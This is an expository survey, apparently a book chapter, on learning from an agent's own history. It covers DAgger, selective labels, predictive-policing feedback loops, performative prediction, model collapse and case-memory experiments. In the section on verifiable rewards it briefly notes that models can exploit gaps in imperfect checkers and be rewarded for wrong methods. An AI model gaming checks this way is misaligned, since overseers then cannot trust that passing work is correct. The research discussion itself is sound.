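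DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$. If the mistake is irreversible, such as a payment to a fraudster, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

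DAgger learns from the agent's history without copying the agent's mistakes, because it takes only the situations from that history and gets the answers from an expert. In the small model above, $m$ would be the expert's error rate, however often the agent went wrong. The disadvantage is that an expert has to label every step.

Later work suggests that plain imitation can do better than the quadratic bound implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single model that can match the expert handles every step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to $T$. Under these assumptions, consulting the expert during the learner's own runs does not improve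 this result in general, though Foster and colleagues think it probably still helps in practice.

Recent experiments with language models support that view. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs, using a larger model as the teacher. Student and teacher took turns at random, the teacher's share of turns fell over time, and the teacher labelled every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, the students solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the tasks. This was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the next-best method, which also used the teacher to guide the student in situations the student had reached. Li and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the teacher taking some of the turns, which keeps early attempts from failing before they reach anything useful. *Imitation Learning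 for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant in which the expert takes over partway through and finishes the task. This gives up DAgger's theoretical guarantee but lets researchers test whether the completed work is correct.

### Customers the agent never sees again

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, so the agent has to wait for the result, but its own decision may prevent that result from ever appearing. For example, a screening agent might decide which new customers may pay 30 days after delivery. It eventually learns whether the customers it approved paid, but no one finds out whether those it refused would have paid. This is selective feedback, and researchers who study lending and bail call the resulting records *selective labels*.

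The agent learns that it wrongly approved a customer when the debt goes bad, but it never learns whether a customer it refused would have paid. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a learner that always follows its current best guess can therefore keep refusing good customers indefinitely.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every stored result is true. A lender has two groups of applicants, one with 90 per cent of the people and the other with 10 per cent, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable setting. At zero, it treats the groups alike and approves everybody. Any higher setting raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's. If the setting starts above zero, only the small group gets loans. Retraining uses only the results of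 those loans, which are all repaid, so it pushes the setting to its maximum. The lender then refuses nine tenths of its good customers with as much confidence as the model allows. If it had everyone's results, it would have chosen zero.

Testing the agent on its own records would not reveal this, because every approval in them was a success. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending models on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

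The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the customers the agent would otherwise refuse, and accept some bad debts in order to learn who repays. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest another. If a lender knows that, say, between 60 and 90 per cent of a refused group would repay, it can train its model against the worst case within that range. In each round, there is a limit to how far the resulting model can be from one trained on full information, and that limit shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the range.

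### Patrols that follow the records

Selective feedback can also mislead an agent about where problems occur. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Their model has two neighbourhoods and one officer. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the other neighbourhood that day add no balls.

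If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives depends on chance. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so the records may show a large difference in crime where none exists.

If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens even when patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B. The odds that the next recorded crime comes from B are

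$$\frac{n_B}{n_A} \times \frac{0.11}{0.10}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls. New records therefore always favour B by 10 per cent more than the existing ones do, and B's share keeps rising.

The theorem describes only the eventual result, which may take a very long time to reach. If A and B start with equal records, A's multiply by roughly $k^{10/11}$ in the time B's multiply by $k$, so B's must grow to about 31 billion times their initial number to make up 90 per cent of the total. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, they need to grow to only 81 times that number. When the difference in rates is small, luck in the early patrols matters much more over any realistic period.

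The correction is to discard records in proportion to how often the officer visits each place. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A and the rest to B, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, both places then contribute the same number of records on average, because 10 per cent of 90 patrols equals 90 per cent of 10. The system could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places. Both methods require at least some visits to B.

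Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, for the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The estimates implied that 56.7 per cent of patrols should go to the first area. In a version of the urn that gradually forgot old records, the uncorrected system eventually sent every patrol to the first area, while the corrected one settled near that share. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it. The tests assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, but real police data often do not reflect that rate. An agent that used its record of past errors to choose which suppliers to audit could create the same feedback loop.

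### Predictions that change the outcome

In the lending and policing examples, the agent's decisions change which facts it sees. They can also change the facts themselves. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

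Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that follows when people act on the model's predictions. The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest results:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is a case with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. The process may never settle. Suppose staff chase the customers the model predicts will pay late, and customers always pay on time when chased and late otherwise. If the model predicts that everyone will pay late, staff chase everyone and everyone pays on time, so retraining makes it predict punctual payment. Staff then stop chasing, everyone pays late, and the next retraining reverses the prediction.

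Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In this condition, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$, which gives it a single minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the final model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. The loss of a large neural network does not curve upwards everywhere, so the theorem does not apply to ordinary weight updates to a language model.

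The model that retraining settles on is called *performatively stable* because it best fits the data it produces. It need not be the most accurate model. Suppose a model predicts the chance of an event, and the true chance is 70 per cent when the model predicts 50 per cent. Each extra point in the prediction raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. Starting from 50 per cent, retraining gives predictions of 70, 74 and 74.8 per cent, and approaches 75, where the prediction equals the true chance. Yet a prediction of about 83 per cent has a lower average squared error. It overstates the chance, but it also raises the true chance to about 77 per cent, which makes the outcome less uncertain. The stable model and the most accurate one are close together when predictions have little influence on outcomes.

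An agent that keeps old records may have an advantage here. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems. But the standard convergence results assume that the learner sees the outcome of every case. A bank whose interest rates affect repayment doesn't meet that assumption, because it sees repayment only from the people it approved.

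## Experiments on models trained on their own output

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which they train a model, have it generate data, and train the next model on that data. They call data made by a model *synthetic* and data from the outside world *real*. Because each round changes the model's weights, the findings apply most directly to agents whose developers retrain them on their own histories. The best-known finding is model collapse, in which the models become less accurate and their output less varied.

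### Nine generations of a small model

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on this synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

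Researchers trained the language model OPT-125M on real articles, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. They tested each generation on real articles using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M's perplexity was 115 before training on the articles and 34 afterwards. Later generations, which trained on none of the original text, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly, though those models also trained for twice as long.

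Even the worst of these scores is well below 115, so the later models still predicted the articles better than a model that had never trained on them. But the text they generated could be nonsensical. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Rare cases disappear first, and this would happen even if every model copied the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes from a foreign tax adviser, and each model generates 1,000 invoices to train the next. The chance that none of them comes from the adviser is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. The next model is then trained without any such invoice, so neither it nor any later model can generate one. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this simplified process all but one kind of case eventually disappear. A case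 that makes up 1 per cent of the original data has a 1 per cent chance of being the one that remains.

Total collapse of this kind can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of generations before it happens grows in proportion to the number of examples per generation. With as much text as the public internet, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. A company with a few thousand invoices has much less protection, and its rarest cases could disappear within a few rounds.

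### Replacing data or adding to it

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at why researchers disagree about the danger. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely as long as developers keep their real data and add synthetic data to it, as they normally do. The researchers still expect models to lose rare cases, but do not know how many or how quickly.

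Much of the evidence for keeping the original data comes from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. After each generation, they either replaced the dataset with the new model's stories or added those stories to it. Each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story when the data was replaced, but the error stayed the same or fell slightly when the new stories were added. To test whether the growing dataset's size explained the difference, they also replaced the data with equally large sets of the new model's stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, which suggests that the benefit came from keeping a fixed reference rather than from human authorship.

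In a similar test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with added data, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose the true answers depend on $d$ numerical features, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a straight-line model is fitted to $T$ real examples. The model then writes new answers for the same $T$ cases, again with random noise, and the next model learns from those. If the new answers replace the old ones, each generation inherits all the earlier errors and adds its own. After $n$ generations, the expected squared error is

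$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

If the data accumulate, the answers added in generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted model by only $1/i$ as much, which adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error:

$$E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, no matter how many terms it has. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond this kind of model.

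| Squared error, compared with the first model | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data each time | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything and add to it | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Keeping all the earlier data prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't make the model better. After ten generations the dataset is ten times as large and the error is 55 per cent higher than in the first generation, whereas ten times as much real data would have cut the error to roughly a tenth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparison with training on the same amount of natural data, and by that definition the model that keeps all its data has collapsed too.

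### Errors that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a mixture of real and synthetic data keeps getting more useful as it grows. Let $n$ now be the total number of examples, $p$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ the average squared gap between the answers that the synthetic source would give without noise and the true ones. When $n$ is large, the error is approximately

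$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so larger datasets eventually stop helping. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse, and warn that even 1 per cent synthetic data can cause it. But the damage can be small. With 100 features, and $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal to 1, the second term is 0.25 when half the dataset is synthetic, and the first term falls to that level at only 400 examples. When 1 per cent is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, and the first term doesn't fall that low until there are a million examples.

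This result is compatible with the finding that adding data is safe, because the two calculations assume different kinds of error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation adds fresh random noise, which partly averages out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that all the synthetic answers have the same bias and that their share stays constant as the dataset grows. A reviewer who always codes trade-fair deliveries to postage makes this second kind of error. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, developers who can tell which examples are synthetic do best by giving them almost no weight once there is plenty of real data.

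Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the synthetic data contains. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of training at a larger scale. Mixing natural text with rephrased versions of existing text caused no decline at the scales tested, but synthetic textbooks often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This is probably because rephrased text keeps the facts of its source, while the content of a synthetic textbook comes from the model itself.

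An average score can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on practice material that the model had generated and accumulated. On school mathematics problems, its strong skills improved while its weak ones got worse. A bookkeeping agent that followed this pattern would get better at monthly utility bills and worse at unusual invoices, where it most needed to improve.

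### How good a filter has to be

These experiments used the generated data without checking it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, added a filter. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is wrong on a share $p$ of them. The filter keeps a right answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the next model learns the correct rule if

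$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Above that limit, it learns the opposite of the correct rule. The condition can be rearranged as $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$, so right answers must outnumber wrong ones in the data that the filter keeps. A model that is wrong 70 per cent of the time can therefore train an accurate successor if the filter keeps 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, since 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones would remain out of every 100. An agent that copies single records needs a stricter filter, because it doesn't pool its examples as training does.

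One experiment used a model trained on 200,000 solved examples to compute eigenvalues, a standard calculation on tables of numbers that ordinary software can check. The model was right to within 1 per cent on a fifth of new problems. It could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. When it generated 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was right for 60 per cent of problems, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right for only 19 per cent.

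New models trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. A filter that kept every right answer and rejected roughly half of the wrong ones was enough to beat the original. Most of the answers that such a filter keeps are still wrong, because four fifths of the model's answers were wrong before filtering. These errors probably do less harm than the two-answer theory implies, because an eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways and the errors aren't all the same false answer.

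A model that does a task well may be poor at selecting another model's best work. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write summaries of news articles and then compared ways of selecting the best ones for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random sample. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a better model than the original. Feng and colleagues think Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn. It also had many more articles to choose from than in its first training, so its success doesn't show that a model can improve without new information.

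### Filtering round after round

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the effect of many rounds of filtering and retraining. In their mathematical model, the verifier (their term for the filter) accepts answers close enough to its own estimate of the truth. Retraining on those answers pulls the model towards that estimate. Suppose a model puts a delivery cost at £120, the true figure is £100 and the verifier's estimate is £95. Over successive rounds, the model's figure falls towards £95. Its error shrinks until the figure reaches £100, then grows towards £5. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change the figure the model approaches.

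Yi and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits followed the same pattern. An image generator began with only 500 real pictures, and after each round they kept the most realistic tenth of its output. After 40 rounds its score, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real pictures. The generator improved because the verifier had been trained on those 60,000 pictures, and its selections gave the generator some of the information in them. With verifiers trained on fewer pictures, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse.

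Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, found a less favourable result with programming models. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected some of them, and the model trained on 5,000 of those it kept. They compared no filter, fixed checks such as whether a program compiles, and filters in which the model scored its own code. In every case, the model ended up worse than it started. The fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. Similarly, an invoice can have a valid account number and a correct total but be recorded in the wrong account.

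Self-review failed in a different way. When the model simply accepted or rejected its own programs, its acceptance scores rose as the programs got worse. A filter that accepts nearly everything has the same effect as no filter, and a model that reviews its own work can end up with such a filter because each round of training changes how it judges work as well as how it produces it.

### Learning from attempts that a test can check

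Training a model on its own attempts is most promising when something outside the model can check whether each attempt worked. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model tries the same problem several times, and a program checks each attempt. The checker might compare a number with the known answer, run code against tests, or verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely, so the model can learn from failures without copying them.

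*Checking the Checkers* (2026) analyses what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that it passes a wrong attempt and $\rho^-$ the chance that it fails a right one. A right attempt earns the reward with probability $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$. The difference between them measures how much the model can learn from the reward:

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

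If a set of tests passes 20 per cent of wrong programs and fails 5 per cent of right ones, the signal is 75 per cent as strong as with perfect tests ($J=0.75$). When both error rates equal $\eta$, the factor is $1-2\eta$, the same factor by which random label noise weakens learning in Angluin and Laird's analysis. At $J=0$ the rewards carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong programs over right ones.

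The formula assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an attempt is right. If a set of tests never includes a leap year, every program that ignores leap years passes, and training reinforces the mistake each time. *Checking the Checkers* cites earlier work showing that models can exploit such gaps. It also points out that faulty reasoning can produce a correct final answer, so a checker that tests only the answer may reward a method that fails on other problems.

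In the eigenvalue experiment, a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy of a model trained on another model's answers. Feng and colleagues also cite earlier successes in programming and Olympiad geometry, where software could reject incorrect solutions. Such gains may not continue indefinitely. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing and eventually negative returns. Yi and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that selecting for the highest reward improves the average reward but eventually destroys variety.

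### From training data to a transaction history

An agent's history has one advantage over the datasets in the collapse experiments, because its tasks come from outside the agent. A model trained on generated invoices can stop producing invoices from foreign tax advisers, but a bookkeeping agent will still receive the adviser's next bill. The agent may no longer know how to code that bill correctly, but it still has the chance to relearn. The closest comparisons are therefore the eigenvalue and linear-regression experiments, in which the questions stay the same and only the answers come from a model.

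Case memory also leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a fixed model that repeatedly rewrites its own output, and argues that this differs from collapse during training because variety can rise as well as fall. But *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that even with fixed weights, a model's answers collapse when it retrieves documents it wrote itself.

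Keeping old data may not protect an agent that relies on case memory. The regression result assumes that each new model learns from every example, including the original ones. An agent that retrieves four records may see none of the originals, even if they are all still in the store. A system that consults only a supplier's last ten invoices is replacing its data, even if it archives the older ones. Many agents also begin with an empty store, so they have no original data to keep unless someone supplies records with answers known to be right.

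Outside verdicts matter in the same way for memory and for training. If a company retrains its agent on bill codings that a reviewer has approved, Yi and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent will move towards the reviewer's understanding of the policy, including any mistakes in it. Bank rejections and suppliers' complaints don't depend on the reviewer's judgment, but they would not expose a bill coded to the wrong account.

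## Experiments on agents that reuse past cases

Xiong and colleagues tested case memory in three agents by running each with the same model on the same tasks and changing only which past cases it could keep. Two agents did clearly worse when they stored all their own work than when they stored none. All three did best when they kept only the answers that matched an answer key.

### Four storage rules

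One agent answered 2,392 questions about hospital patients by writing code to search their health records. Another planned a car's path for the next three seconds in each of 2,000 traffic scenes. A network-security agent used measurements of internet traffic to assign each of 1,200 cases one of 34 labels, most of them types of attack. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each started with a store of 100 or 180 worked cases.

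Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for adding to the agents' store of past cases. The first added nothing, the second added every case, and the third used a language model to select which cases to keep. The fourth kept a case only if the agent's answer matched the answer key, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
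|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that match the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are the shares of tasks done correctly. A driving path counts as correct if it is, on average, within 2.5 metres of the path in the dataset.

The health-records agent that saved everything ended with 2,411 records, and only about one in eight of those it had added was right. It did worse than an agent that used a fixed set of 100 good cases. Xiong and colleagues did not test an agent without any records, so their results don't show whether the agent that saved everything would have done better with no memory.

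On health records, the model filter almost doubled the agent's accuracy compared with the fixed store, even though more than half of the cases it kept were wrong. The filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task, not a separate judge. The agent kept nearly 1,800 of its own cases, but only about 750 of its answers were right. The signal probably excluded runs in which the agent got stuck, and that may have been enough to help an agent that failed five times out of six with the fixed store. In the small model of the feedback loop given earlier, an agent that errs more often without its records can likewise benefit from a weaker filter.

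On the driving task, the agent did worse when a language model filtered the cases it added than when it added none. In a separate request, the model checked whether the path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. A path can pass all three checks and still be far from the one in the dataset, so the filter admitted cases that the final score counted as failures.

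The intrusion results hardly differ. With 1,200 tasks and accuracy near 60 per cent, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the first three rules can't be ranked and even the answer key's three-point gain is uncertain. The records did affect this agent, though, because later deleting some of them changed its accuracy much more, both up and down.

### How closely agents copy

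To find out why the stored cases had such an effect, Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each new task resembled the most similar task the agent retrieved, and how closely the agent's new output resembled the output in the retrieved record. For health records, they measured task similarity by comparing the wording of the questions, and output similarity by running the two pieces of code through a plagiarism detector.

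As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches for each new task, and their outputs became more similar to the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency *experience-following*. One storage rule can help while another harms because a large store nearly always contains a close match, which the agent largely repeats whether it is right or wrong. On driving tasks, agents with carefully filtered stores succeeded more often as the matches got closer, while agents with unfiltered stores had low success rates even with close matches.

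The correlation alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Two invoices for parcels should both go to postage even if the agent never looks at the first while coding the second. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested for copying more directly by tampering with the retrieved cases. They emptied the cases but left the headings in place, shuffled the steps, or substituted cases from unrelated tasks. On most tasks, success fell substantially when the cases were empty or irrelevant, so the agents had been using what the cases contained. The pattern also held for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. (The same agents often ignored lessons condensed from past cases.)

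Questions that a model can answer from general knowledge were an exception. On one set of questions that required combining several facts, an agent scored 62 per cent with relevant past cases and 63 per cent with irrelevant ones. A company's own policy for coding transactions isn't general knowledge, so a bookkeeping agent probably relies more on its records than this agent did on its past cases.

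Agents copy working habits as well as answers. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave six models an earlier task that a later change had made out of date. In some runs the researchers wrote the record of that task, and one version ended with the agent reading back what it had saved to check it. After seeing that record, the models read back their own work 84 per cent of the time and succeeded in 88 per cent of runs. When the record left out the checking step, the figures were 17 and 58 per cent. When the models had done the earlier task themselves, the figures were 30 and 46 per cent. *Experience Rot* points out that researchers who test memory with tidy, hand-written histories may therefore miss most of the harm that an agent's own history can do.

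### Replacing the wrong answers

An unfiltered store differs from a fixed one in size and variety as well as accuracy. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent, replacing the stored path in each retrieved case with the correct one.

All the agents that learned from their own paths immediately fell behind their error-free versions. The gap widened for the agents that stored everything or used the model filter, as one would expect if wrong records were producing more wrong records. But the agent that used the answer key gradually caught up and, after about 2,000 tasks, slightly overtook its error-free version. This may be because a model can imitate its own successful work more easily than a path from the dataset, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

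The agent that stored everything ended with 2,125 records and the one with the model filter with 1,161, but the two performed about equally well in the error-free versions, so the extra cases added little. The unfiltered agent's trouble on driving came mainly from wrong answers in its records, because it performed well when the same cases had correct answers.

Wrong records can do harm even if the agent never adds to them. In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the driving agent's starting cases and ran it on 500 scenes. Performance dropped quickly even when the store of cases was fixed, so the agent could not add errors of its own. A company that loads several years of miscoded invoices into a new agent could see the same effect on the first day.

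In *StateWise* (2026), researchers changed one record that the task depended on in each of 150 cases and left everything else the same. That one error made agents fail tasks and take unsafe actions. Deleting the bad record reduced the harm but did not restore performance, because the agent then lacked information it needed. For example, if an agent has stored the wrong bank details for a supplier, deleting them prevents a misdirected payment, but someone still has to supply the right ones.

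### Deleting records

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for removing stored cases. One removes cases the agent rarely uses. The health-records agent, for example, checked its store every 200 tasks and deleted any case it hadn't retrieved since the last check. The other removes a case that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the average score on those tasks is too low. In each experiment, the same judge decided which cases to add and scored the later tasks.

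| Judge and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Answer key, delete rarely used cases | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Answer key, delete cases with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Answer key, both rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model, delete rarely used cases | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
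| Model, delete cases with poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Model, both rules | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely used cases lowered scores by at most 1.5 percentage points and made the stores much smaller. With the answer key as judge, the health-records agent did as well with 302 records as with 1,012. Most of what an agent saves seems redundant, at least when its tasks repeat as much as these do.

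Deleting cases with poor results improved accuracy for all three agents when the answer key was used for judging. Almost every case in those stores had already matched the answer key, so most of the deleted records were correct. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted health-records cases looked as similar to new tasks as the cases the agent kept, but the agent's output resembled the deleted cases much less. They call this *misaligned experience replay*. The parcel bills that misled the Northgate agent about display stands are the same kind of record, since they were correctly coded and similar to the new task.

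With the model as judge, the same rule cut intrusion accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, a much larger drop than chance would usually produce in 1,200 tasks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about the task and deleted good cases. The judge also let many wrong cases into the store. The store ended with 1,115 records, slightly more than without deletion, so the judge must have accepted at least 1,015 of the agent's 1,200 answers, although only about 640 were right.

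A good case can get a low score even when the judge evaluates every result correctly. The health-records agent retrieves four cases at a time, so a good case that often appears with three bad ones will have a poor average. In these experiments, deleting cases with poor averages helped more than such mistakes hurt, but only when the judge had the right answers.

### Keeping only the successes

In *StreamBench*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) had already compared storage rules on a wider range of tasks. After each answer, the agent was told only whether it was right. One version of the agent stored every answer, marked as right or wrong, and another stored only the right answers. The scores below are averages for three inexpensive models of the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

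| Task | No records | All answers, with verdicts | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 52.9% | 54.0% | 70.6% |
| Database queries (Spider test) | 67.9% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Python programming | 37.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| Using online tools | 61.4% | 64.3% | 71.3% |

Storing every answer with an accurate verdict beat having no records on six of the seven tests, but storing only right answers was better on all seven. Wu and colleagues tested whether the wrong answers were to blame by giving agents only wrong answers, clearly marked as wrong. Performance fell, sometimes below that of an agent with no records. The models evidently had difficulty using marked mistakes as examples of what to avoid. A stronger model, GPT-4o, also improved when given its own right answers, scoring 92.0 per cent on diagnosis, up from 70.6 per cent without records.

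Kearns and Li's theory suggested that discarding failures could hurt a learner whose approvals are unreliable. *StreamBench* doesn't test that case because its simulated feedback is always correct, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier. In their experiments with false records about an invented company, Chen and colleagues also tried marking the records, but the marks changed the outcome only when they were correlated with whether the records were true.

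An agent that keeps only its successes can improve a good deal without new instructions from people. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, gave GPT-4o-mini between 4 and 18 human examples, let it attempt practice tasks, and saved each successful attempt. They then tested it on new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, its success rate rose from 73 to 89 per cent, slightly above the 88 per cent that the larger GPT-4o achieved with only the human examples. Its success rate rose from 75 to 79 per cent on database queries, and from 55 to 64 per cent on a puzzle game about combining elements.

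Most of the improvement came early. In ALFWorld, the agent reached 84 per cent after 100 practice tasks, and the next 3,400 added only five percentage points. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new case less often, so each one has less effect.

Results also varied between runs with the same tasks and procedure. Chance differences in the first few successes led the agent towards different methods, which its later successes reinforced. Chen and colleagues found the same sensitivity to early records in stores whose initial records were mostly false, but in this experiment it occurred even though the agent saved only successful attempts.

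Some of those successes later caused failures. An agent can complete a task despite a bad decision along the way, and a record of the whole attempt preserves the bad decision as part of a successful example. A clerk might pay the right supplier after first opening three wrong accounts, and a new clerk who copied the steps exactly would open them too. To find such cases, Sarukkai and colleagues gave each stored attempt $\tau$ a score:

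$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

The sum covers every later task $i$ for which the agent retrieved the attempt. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the attempt during that task. An attempt retrieved six times in a task that succeeded and twice in one that failed scores 0.75.

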